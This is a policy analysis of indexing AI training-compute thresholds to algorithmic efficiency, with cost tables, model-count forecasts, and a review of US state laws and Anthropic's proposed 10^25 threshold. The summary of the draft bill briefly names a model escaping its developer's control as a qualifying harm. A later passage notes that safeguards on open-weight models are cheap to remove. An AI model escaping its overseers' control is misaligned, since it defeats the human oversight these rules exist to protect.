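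Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the point by experiment. They trained small models on combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models had cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, they cut it by a factor of only about 1.57 a year. Patel and Han list reasons the rate is so low: their runs were tiny, the ten tests were easy, and they left out synthetic data.

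Distillation can also make progress look faster, because the compute counted for the student model leaves out the teacher's. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from the Rosetta Stone paper for this reason. Scher kept them, arguing that developers will naturally use existing models to train new ones. Scher's choice fits a catch-up rate better. It is also the only practical one, since developers often don't say whether they distilled a model.

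None of these estimates fully captures the gains from training done after pre-training, because companies publish little about how much compute that later training uses. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some tests as they would have from about ten times more pre-training compute. The scores in Scher's analysis reflect much of that benefit, but the analysis doesn't count the extra computation the models do each time they answer.

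Estimates that agree may do so by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that imply halving times of six to eight months, but argues that each describes something different. One, for example, describes the cost of running models rather than training them. Ho's best guess is that training, including its later stages, becomes 10 times more efficient each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

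### Savings that grow with the training run

Most of these studies assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The 2024 study implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, which they tried to trace to particular inventions.

They began with ablation experiments, which measure how much worse a system gets when one improvement is removed. In a small transformer, they replaced components such as the optimizer, which adjusts the parameters during training, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements had saved less than half the compute. The separate gains since the LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced, multiplied to 21.7. But a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times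 as efficient as an LSTM, so their benefits overlapped. Adding published estimates for better data and other improvements they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each:

loss above the minimum = A × (training compute)^(−α)

The minimum is the error that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The two exponents imply that this ratio grows roughly as compute to the power 0.39, or 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. When Gundlach and colleagues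 removed improvements made after 2017 from the transformer, α barely changed, at 0.089. Those improvements save about the same proportion of compute at every size tested.

Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352. A further factor of 3.7 comes from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which also helps more in large runs. Together these two changes make up 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, where gains that multiply can be added. For a run of 10^16 operations, the gain over the same period might be only 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year.

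Measured progress also depends on the algorithm used as the starting point. If developers keep enlarging their training runs and change nothing else, their efficiency rises about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer. A regulator whose index starts in 2026 should measure against the methods of 2026, because an average that goes back to 2012 includes the one-time gain from inventing the transformer.

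The experiments were very small, with the largest using about 10^18 operations, so the 2023 figures rest on a long extrapolation. The estimated total gain is 3,360, but it could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 if the gap between the two exponents changes by 25 percent. The exact share of 88 percent is uncertain, although the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in all of these tests.

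### What scale dependence does to an index

If methods improve more slowly for small runs, an index based on large ones will overstate what developers can do below the threshold. The error grows as the threshold falls, because the index keeps applying the large-run rate to smaller and smaller runs. If g were 3 for runs of 10^26 operations but only 2 for runs of 10^24, and changed smoothly with size, an index fixed at 3 would set the threshold 1.7 times too low after four years and nearly 10 times too low after eight.

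In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, James Tillman estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers who kept enlarging their training runs, but every 13 months at a constant 10^18 operations. These estimates, which use figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, correspond to g values of 3.3 and 1.9. The slower rate still comes almost entirely from the transformer. Tillman concludes that a ceiling on training runs would hold back capabilities for longer than MIRI's threefold rate suggests, and that governments would have less need to restrict research.

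Davidson (2026), also at Forethought, thinks the effect is smaller for the rates that AI companies measure internally. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson agrees that scale-dependent methods make it less likely that AI could rapidly improve itself without more chips. How much less depends on how a company measures progress. Davidson guesses that companies compare methods every few months. Training runs grow little in that time, so a company is unlikely to mistake the benefit of a larger run for the benefit of a new method.

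That would make a company's recent figures a better basis for an index than a comparison with the LSTMs of 2012, but it wouldn't make them valid for smaller runs. In Davidson's made-up example, a method makes training 4 times as efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. A regulator would need to measure efficiency gains near the current threshold, and measure them again each time the threshold fell.

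Evidence also suggests that small models have improved quickly. Mertens and colleagues found that better methods matter most below the frontier, and Scher's fastest rates weren't confined to the highest scores. Both results can be consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, which measured loss on the same text for every model and involved no distillation, whereas developers of small commercial models can choose better data and use stronger models to train their own. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, which have room to absorb mediocre text.

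The right g for small runs therefore depends partly on whether developers can distill larger models. Under the American state laws they can, because anyone who meets the duties may train above the threshold. Under a worldwide ceiling, developers could still distill existing models, but no stronger ones would appear. Distillation would then add less each year, so a rate measured in today's market would be too high.

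A ceiling might also change what researchers work on. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they were enlarging their runs. If governments capped the size of runs, researchers might get better at small ones, as academic groups already do to some extent. Tillman's ceiling would then lose its effect faster than the historical figures imply.

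### How errors in the rate compound

Suppose a legislator writes an index with the wrong rate. After t years, the threshold will be wrong by a factor of

(rate in the law / true rate)^t

A threshold that starts at 10^26 operations falls to 1.2 × 10^24 after four years if it is indexed at g = 3, and to 7.7 × 10^22 at g = 6. Doubling the rate therefore makes the threshold 16 times lower. The table projects the published estimates four years ahead, which several of their authors would object to.

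| Source | What it measured | g | Threshold after one year | Threshold after four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Scores of very small models | 1.57 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, extrapolated to 2023 runs | 2.1 | 4.8 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers | 3.5 | 2.9 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^23 |
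| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Test scores of the most capable models | 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Ho's best guess for all training | 10 | 10^25 | 10^22 |
| Scher, median | Cheapest model at each score | 16 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^21 |
| Scher, weighted average | Cheapest model at each score | 57 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^18 |

The highest and lowest thresholds differ by a factor of 36 after one year and by more than a million after four. A single A100 chip running at its full rated speed could perform 9.5 × 10^18 operations in about eight hours. But Scher measured how fast developers caught up over two years when reasoning training was new and many had inefficient models to improve on. That pace may not continue for another four years, so these figures don't show that a chip will soon be able to train a model as good as today's best in a working day.

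Even one researcher's estimate is too uncertain to set a long schedule for lowering the threshold. Ho's range for the yearly efficiency gain runs from a factor of 2 to a factor of 50. After four years, a threshold that started at 10^26 operations would be 6.3 × 10^24 at the low end of that range and 1.6 × 10^19 at the high end.

### Which rate a legislator should use

Policy writers already draw on different estimates from this literature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites algorithmic efficiency gains of 2 to 6 times a year, based on a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), which warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 times. It concludes that a threshold "must be lowered" if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models beneath it. That conclusion holds at any of these rates, but it doesn't establish how far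 legislators should lower the threshold.

If the aim is to keep covering the same capability, a rate of 3x a year is probably too low for now. It comes from pre-training alone, and developers can also use better data, reasoning training and distillation. Ho's guess of 10x is a more reasonable central figure, but an automatic rule doesn't have to use the central figure. If legislators chose 3x and the true rate was 10x, the threshold would be 3.3 times too high after a year, and they could correct it at the next review. If they chose 10x and the true rate was 3x, the law would cover models well below the intended capability, and reach further below it each year until it was amended.

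A rate of 3 is therefore defensible for a year or two for reports and safety duties. A higher rate is more suitable for a ceiling meant to prevent a catastrophe, because missing a dangerous run could be much worse than forbidding a safe one.

Regulators can avoid most of the compounding error by measuring how much compute a capability requires instead of projecting it from a rate. At each review, they would look for the smallest amount of compute with which developers had recently reached the chosen capability and set the threshold there. If they misjudged that amount by a factor of two every time, the threshold would still be off by a factor of two after four years, whereas an index that assumed twice the true annual improvement factor would be off by a factor of 16.

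To lower the threshold as algorithms improve, regulators need a capability they can test, and they need to be careful with outliers. Scher found that early versions of the analysis gave rates around 200 because the database had the wrong compute for a couple of models. A regulator who set the threshold by the single most efficient model could write the same kind of error into law, so the threshold should move only after several developers have reached the capability with about that much compute.

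### Who could measure it

The companies that know most about algorithmic progress have little reason to publish what they know. Outsiders need a model's training compute, capability and release date to estimate the rate of progress, but they lack the training compute for many of the best commercial models. Davidson wants AI companies to publish data on how much their methods improve, and he and Tillman discuss the case for making such data public in Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026).

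A regulator could require companies to share these comparisons confidentially. This would add little work, because companies already test new methods before committing a large run to them. But a company that knew its results would lower the threshold would have a reason to understate them, so an inspector would need to see the original experiments rather than a summary.

A government institute could also make its own measurements by training models each year with the best published methods, as Patel and Han did on a tiny scale. According to the figures in MIRI's draft agreement, a run of 10^24 operations takes 16 H100 chips two years, so 192 chips, which would have cost about $6 million in 2025, could finish it in two months. Several runs of different sizes would show whether new methods save as much compute in smaller runs as in larger ones.

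Such tests would miss secret methods and so understate what frontier companies can do. They might be more accurate for the smaller developers near a falling threshold. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that if frontier companies keep their improvements secret, progress for everyone else could slow substantially. A g based on frontier companies' private results would then lower the threshold faster than smaller developers could improve.

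### If AI does the research

All of these rates describe a period in which people did most of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Tadepalli (2026) of GovAI, relates the speed of progress to the amount of research behind it. The paper focuses mainly on the efficiency of running models rather than training them, and pools four estimates to get an improvement of about 2.5 times a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year over roughly the same period, so each doubling of research effort went with about 1.07 doublings of efficiency (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52).

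If the same relation holds for training, and if AI systems make research effort grow fivefold a year, g would be 5^1.07, or about 5.6. The low and high ends of Tadepalli's interval would give about 2 and 58. Hiring could also slow before AI can replace many researchers, which would lower g.

In about half of Tadepalli's simulations, progress keeps accelerating even with no additional chips or people. Tadepalli warns against treating that share as a probability because the inputs are so uncertain, the rate of efficiency progress most of all. The model also leaves out possible shortages of compute for experiments and large training runs, which Ho expects to be a serious obstacle. Data work may be easier to speed up. Patel and Han relay Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could try different data and see which trains better models.

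Ho still gives roughly a 15 percent chance that, once AI automates AI research, methods will improve 100,000-fold within a year. A capability that took 10^26 operations in January would then take 10^21 by December. A threshold indexed to any of the central estimates would be at least a thousand times too high by the end of that year.

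## Whom a falling threshold would reach

Whichever rate legislators choose, a falling threshold newly affects people who can afford the smaller training runs it starts to cover. At late-2026 prices, renting chips for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $194 million. A run of 10^23 costs about $194,000, which a university department could pay.

### What each threshold costs

Converting operations into money requires a chip's speed, its utilization (the share of that speed a training run achieves), and its hourly rent. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 percent utilization, the middle of the range used in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), it performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Customers paid an average of $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With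 Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the composite price in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* was $2.82 in November. The table uses $2.80.

| Training compute | H100 chip-hours | Rental cost | Chips for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 69 million | $194 million | 32,000 |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | $19 million | 3,200 |
| 10^24 | 690,000 | $1.9 million | 320 |
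| 10^23 | 69,000 | $194,000 | 32 |

These costs could easily be off by a factor of two. They double at 20 percent utilization, and training with 8-bit numbers can roughly halve them. Advertised prices are also higher than what customers pay. At the median advertised rate of $3.53 an hour, 10^25 operations cost $25 million.

Renting newer chips doesn't currently make training cheaper. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations a second as the H100, but EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put its rent at $9.52 an hour in late November, 3.4 times the H100's. A run of 10^25 operations would need only about 1,400 B200s for 90 days, but renting them would cost $29 million.

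Final training runs took up less than half of the research computing budgets that Epoch AI examined at companies including MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers of open-weight models. Most of the rest went to experiments and abandoned attempts. A team that copies a published recipe can skip many of those, so the table's figures are closer to the full cost for imitators than for pioneers.

### How many models the forecasts put above each line

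A fixed threshold covers more models each year because developers keep spending more on training. In Epoch AI's main projection, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. Higher spending accounts for a factor of about three, cheaper hardware for 1.3, and longer runs for most of the rest.

The hardware part of that growth has stalled, at least for people who rent. SemiAnalysis' price for an H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, and has barely moved since. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that the median listed price of the newest generation of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, though the mix of chips changed. If rental prices stay this high, the number of models above a fixed threshold will grow mainly because companies have more money to spend.

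Two groups published forecasts in spring 2025. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from the world's total AI computing, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40 percent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that. They divided the training share among large and small models in the proportions developers had used from 2017 to 2023. When they applied the method to 2020 to 2023, the true counts all fell within its 90 percent intervals, but this is a fairly weak test because they had fitted the method to the same years.

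Epoch AI first projected the size of the largest training run, then estimated how many models would come close to it and how many would be much smaller. It also worked out a conservative scenario, in which investment levels off, and an aggressive one, in which a single computing cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030.

| By the end of | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
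|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 30 (10 to 80) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | |
| 2029 | | | 235 (61 to 528) |

The ranges are 90 percent intervals for Kumar and Manning, and the conservative and aggressive scenarios for Epoch AI.

So far the forecasts look too high. CSIS found only three models above 10^26 in May 2026, when both forecasts had predicted more than that by the end of 2025. Missing data probably explains some of the shortfall, since companies now publish little about their training runs. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that it could not rule out. It put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the American threshold, while CSIS put it above the threshold a year later. But some of the shortfall is real. Anthropic has disclosed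 that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations, so one of the richest developers has been crossing the threshold less often than forecasters expected.

Kumar and Manning's figures also roughly indicate how many models a falling threshold would add. By their median forecasts, developers will release 57 models above 10^26 operations in 2027 and 2028, and 88 above 10^25. A threshold that started at 10^26 at the end of 2026 and fell with g = 3 would reach 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, so it would cover between 57 and 88 of the new models. A threshold fixed at 10^26 would therefore cover most of the same models.

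A threshold below 10^25 would cover many more models, and their number is less certain. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models probably above 10^23, about ten times as many as were above 10^25. Both forecasts use a database of notable models, which misses many small ones, and Epoch AI warns that the true count near 10^23 could easily be four times its projection.

Both groups thought the growing number of covered models would be a problem for regulators even if nobody lowered the threshold. Epoch AI wrote that regulators would have to handle many more models or raise the threshold. Kumar and Manning suggested lighter duties for less risky models as another way to cope. They also found that a threshold set at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

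### Which open-weight models are near the lines

Open-weight developers often publish the size of a model and the amount of text they trained it on, so anyone can estimate its training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations. The larger estimates in this table are from Epoch AI.

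| Open-weight model | Training compute | Highest line it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Grok 2 (xAI) | 3.0 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | 1.8 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 5 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 3.0 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
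| LLM-jp-4 8B | 5.4 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | 2.4 × 10^23 | 10^23 |

If the American states cut their threshold to 10^25, it would cover models the size of the first four. All four date from 2024, although xAI published Grok 2's weights only in 2025, as The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reported. The best-known open-weight models of 2025 used less compute and would fall below a 10^25 threshold, but a cut to 10^24 would also cover models their size.

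One model trained with far more compute may join the list. Elon Musk confirmed in February 2026 that xAI would open-source Grok 3, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). Epoch AI estimates Grok 3's training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put it over the American threshold even if the threshold were not lowered.

The largest open-weight models of 2026 are harder to place above or below a threshold. Forkast counted four Chinese releases between July 27 and August 25, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the model's active parameters, but estimating compute also requires the number of training tokens. The next table shows how many tokens would put each of several 2026 models over a threshold.

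| Model | Active parameters | Tokens to pass 10^24 | Tokens to pass 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 1.6 trillion | 16 trillion |
| Qwen3.8 | 95 billion | 1.8 trillion | 18 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 3.4 trillion | 34 trillion |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 billion | 9.3 trillion | 93 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8 or 16 billion | 21 or 10 trillion | 208 or 104 trillion |

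Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, and the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a separate and fully open family, was trained on 15.1 trillion. If Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 were trained on about as much text, both would be just under 10^25 before any reinforcement learning, which the American laws also count. Both are therefore probably close to 10^25 or above it. Neither is likely to be near 10^26, because even Kimi K3 would need 160 trillion tokens to reach it.

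DeepSeek's models show how quickly efficiency gains can take an open developer below a compute threshold. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that, in DeepSeek's own tests, the new base model matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro with at most a third of the active parameters. If DeepSeek had trained each on 40 trillion tokens, V4-Pro would have taken 1.2 × 10^25 operations and V4.1-Flash at most 3.8 × 10^24, so a 10^25 threshold would cover only V4-Pro. DeepSeek credits part of the gain to better training data.

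A threshold of 10^23 would reach a different group of developers. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two fairly small Japanese models, each trained on 10.5 trillion tokens, with their full training settings published. At the rental prices above, the larger model would cost about $1 million to train and the smaller about $470,000. Covering projects this small makes sense only if the index has tracked efficiency accurately.

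### How revenue and cost tests change the answer

After the state Senate passed an earlier version of SB 53, California's legislators raised the bill's revenue test from $100 million a year to $500 million to reduce opposition, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Smaller developers must still publish a short transparency report. Its basic items are the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Most developers already include nearly all of this in the notes they release with a model, and the law allows those notes to serve as the report.

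The revenue test counts affiliated companies, so it doesn't protect the open-model teams of large firms. Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Alibaba would have the full set of duties for any open-weight model above the threshold. In July 2026, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all open-weight models from Chinese companies, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Two of those companies, Tencent and Xiaomi, have revenues far above $500 million. The other three, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, are much smaller and might owe only the lighter duties.

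Revenue is also a poor measure of what a developer can build. A start-up with $300 million from investors and no sales could train a model above 10^26 operations without needing a safety framework or an audit. If the threshold fell to 10^24, a bank or carmaker with billions in sales would need both if it spent $2 million training a model for its own customers. As the threshold falls, the revenue test will more often impose the heavy duties on large companies that are far from the frontier.

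A cost test can limit which models a falling threshold reaches. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered a model above 10^26 operations only if its compute had cost more than $100 million. At $2.80 an hour, $100 million buys about 5 × 10^25 operations. If New York had kept that floor and indexed the 10^26 figure, the index would have had no further effect after about eight months at g = 3, because models costing less would have stayed exempt however far the threshold fell. If rents dropped, the floor would have exempted larger models each year. The amendments of March 2026 removed the floor, so nothing in the New York law would now stop a falling threshold from reaching cheap models.

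The original RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, which buys about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. But its duties applied only to developers who had spent a total of over $100 million training frontier models, so they covered a large company's smaller models but not a start-up that distilled a single one. Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, notes that New York's version exempted universities doing academic research, while California's law has no such exemption. The difference hardly matters at a threshold of 10^26 operations, because few universities can spend $194 million on one model, but at 10^23 it would determine whether many of them had to file reports.

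People who modify open-weight models would mostly stay outside California's SB 53 at any threshold. There are many of them, since Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to Counterpoint Research. SB 53 counts later modifications toward a model's total compute, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute themselves. A company that spends $10,000 fine-tuning Kimi K3 wouldn't become a frontier developer, even if Kimi K3 exceeded the threshold. European law may cover more of these companies, since Kumar and Manning think its duties could extend to those that modify a covered model.

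These exemptions protect hobbyists and most small developers. They also exempt anyone who removes the safeguards from a powerful open model, because doing so takes very little compute. A lower threshold could make the original developer test for that possibility before releasing the weights, but it would give regulators no authority over the person who removes the safeguards.

### Where enforcement stops working

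Regulators can enforce a rule about published models at fairly low levels of compute, because publishing weights is a public act. They can calculate a model's training compute from its parameter and token counts. If a developer discloses neither, they may have to guess from test scores. Epoch AI checked this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated Qwen2.5-72B at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. Unless regulators can demand records, a falling threshold will be easiest to enforce against the developers who are most open about their work.

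A ceiling has to stop secret training, which is harder to police. The next table assumes 40 percent utilization and uses MIRI's estimate that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers.

| Training compute | One server with eight H100s | One H100 | A home computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 10 years | 79 years | Centuries |
| 10^23 | 1 year | 8 years | 24 to 79 years |
| 10^22 | 5 weeks | 10 months | 2 to 8 years |
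| 10^21 | 4 days | 4 weeks | 3 to 10 months |

(MIRI's estimate that 16 H100s need two years to reach 10^24 assumes they run at their full rated speed. At 40 percent they would need five.)

Cloud companies can probably help regulators find runs of 10^24 FLOP, since a customer who rents 320 chips for three months is easy to notice. A run of 10^23 needs only 32 chips for the same period, which is an ordinary order, and Sarı tracks 75 companies that rent out chips. Below 10^23, a developer can do without a cloud company. By Epoch AI's figures, an eight-chip H100 server cost about $190,000 to $380,000 in 2023, including networking, so many firms and laboratories can afford one. Enforcement against secret runs therefore starts to fail somewhere between 10^24 and 10^23, and by 10^22 inspectors would have to watch individual servers.

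An index at g = 3 would lower the threshold to 10^23 in a little over six years, and hardware will probably have improved by then. If chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.3 a year, as Epoch AI projects, a server that costs as much as today's eight-chip server would then finish a 10^23 run in about ten weeks.

Critics such as Toner and Lambert see this limit as a reason to prepare for dangerous capabilities instead of trying to contain them, but MIRI's researchers use it to argue for acting while dangerous training runs still need large clusters. The two sides disagree about how valuable a few years of delay would be.

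A reporting or testing rule can be useful without stopping every secret training run. Companies have to release their models to get customers, and open-weight developers have to publish their weights to get users, so regulators can find most of the models people will use. The rule will miss a criminal group that trains in secret, though such a group can usually download an existing model instead of training its own.

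## A test case: moving the US threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations

In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed that federal safety duties should start at 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, which Anthropic had accepted nine months earlier. David Sacks thinks the lower threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Anthropic's staff reply that developers can now build some of the best models in the world with less than 10^26 operations.

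### From 10^26 to 10^25 in nine months

When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, it called the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. It also praised the bill for exempting start-ups and smaller companies, which it considered less likely to develop powerful models. Earlier that year, in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, the company had suggested limiting such rules to developers with yearly revenue of around $100 million, or with research or capital spending of around $1 billion, and reviewing those figures periodically. Readers of Anthropic's 2025 statements could therefore have known that the scope might change, but not that the compute threshold would fall tenfold within a year.

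The proposed US threshold of 10^25 operations appeared in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of recommendations mainly for the federal government. The framework combines the lower compute threshold with a test of the developer's size.

| | California SB 53 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Size test for the main duties | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, counting affiliates | Over $500 million in yearly revenue from AI, or over $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development |
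| Developers that fail the size test | Transparency and incident reports | No duties |
| Independent evaluation | Not required | Required regularly, starting within six months of enactment |

The size test limits which developers the tenfold cut affects. A start-up with little revenue could train a model at 10^26 operations and have no obligations under the framework, whereas California would require it to publish a transparency report. A bank or carmaker that trains a model for its own customers would usually be exempt too, because the framework counts only revenue from AI. But a start-up that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research would be covered even if it had no sales, which closes a gap in California's law.

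A threshold of 10^25 operations excludes very few companies that meet the size test. At late-2026 rental prices, a run of that size costs about $19 million, or 4 percent of $500 million in revenue, compared with 39 percent for a run of 10^26. So at the lower threshold, most exempt companies are exempt because of the size test, and the compute threshold mainly excludes large companies that train only small models or none.

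The framework gives "our current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models" as the basis for its thresholds but shows no calculation. It would adjust the $500 million figure for inflation, but it has no formula for adjusting the compute figure as algorithms become more efficient. Instead, a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic expects that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and suggests that regulators might then add a threshold based on capabilities.

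The framework would also add duties for the developers it covers. They would have to certify each year that they had followed their own safety framework, publish a risk report at least every six months, and give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models. Better algorithms can justify lowering the threshold, but these added duties need a separate justification.

### The leaked draft bill

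On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

Most early critics thought the draft was too weak, for reasons that had little to do with compute. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected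 that the evaluators could certify themselves, and that the draft would override the California, New York and Illinois laws without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded to complaints about the draft's "risk thresholds", but he meant the figures for deaths and damage, rather than compute. Anthropic had copied those figures from California law, and Cimino accepted that it was probably time to re-evaluate them (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

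Accounts of the draft contain much less information for small developers. Neither Hashim nor TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) mentions a size test or any special treatment of open-weight models. An Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that the draft "represents the proposals" in the June framework, so it probably kept the framework's size test. If it did, some start-ups would have benefited, because the draft would have overridden state rules on public disclosure without imposing federal duties on those companies instead.

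The framework's obligations for developers don't mention open weights either, but open developers couldn't comply with one of its suggested penalties. In extreme cases, an agency could require a developer to restrict access to a deployed model, which is impossible once the weights are public. But an open developer could obey an order blocking release in advance as easily as any other developer. Open-source advocates therefore have more reason to ask which orders a regulator could give after release than whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26.

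No member of Congress has introduced the Anthropic draft, and the company has since distanced itself from parts of it. Cimino described it as a translation of the framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices, and promised to revise the wording on state laws. In December, Dario Amodei said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) that Amodei thought the draft should not have looked like a complete bill and that its provision on state laws was too broad. He listed the measures Anthropic would now support, none of which depends on a particular compute threshold: internal risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with access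 like an employee's, waiting periods to slow AI systems' work on their successors, and delays to releases that pose serious risks.

The 10^25 threshold remains a recommendation in a company's policy paper. The main competing proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. An earlier discussion draft of the act set thresholds of roughly 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*.

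### Sacks's objection

Sacks had already been arguing with Anthropic about open-weight models. In July he said that labeling Chinese models as products of intellectual property theft would deter the American companies that build on them, such as Thinking Machines and Cursor. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition".

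Sacks addressed the compute threshold the day after the draft leaked. He allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but wrote that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30 he argued that the rules would burden smaller firms more than large ones. EconoTimes reports that leading models are at about 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed threshold of 10^25.

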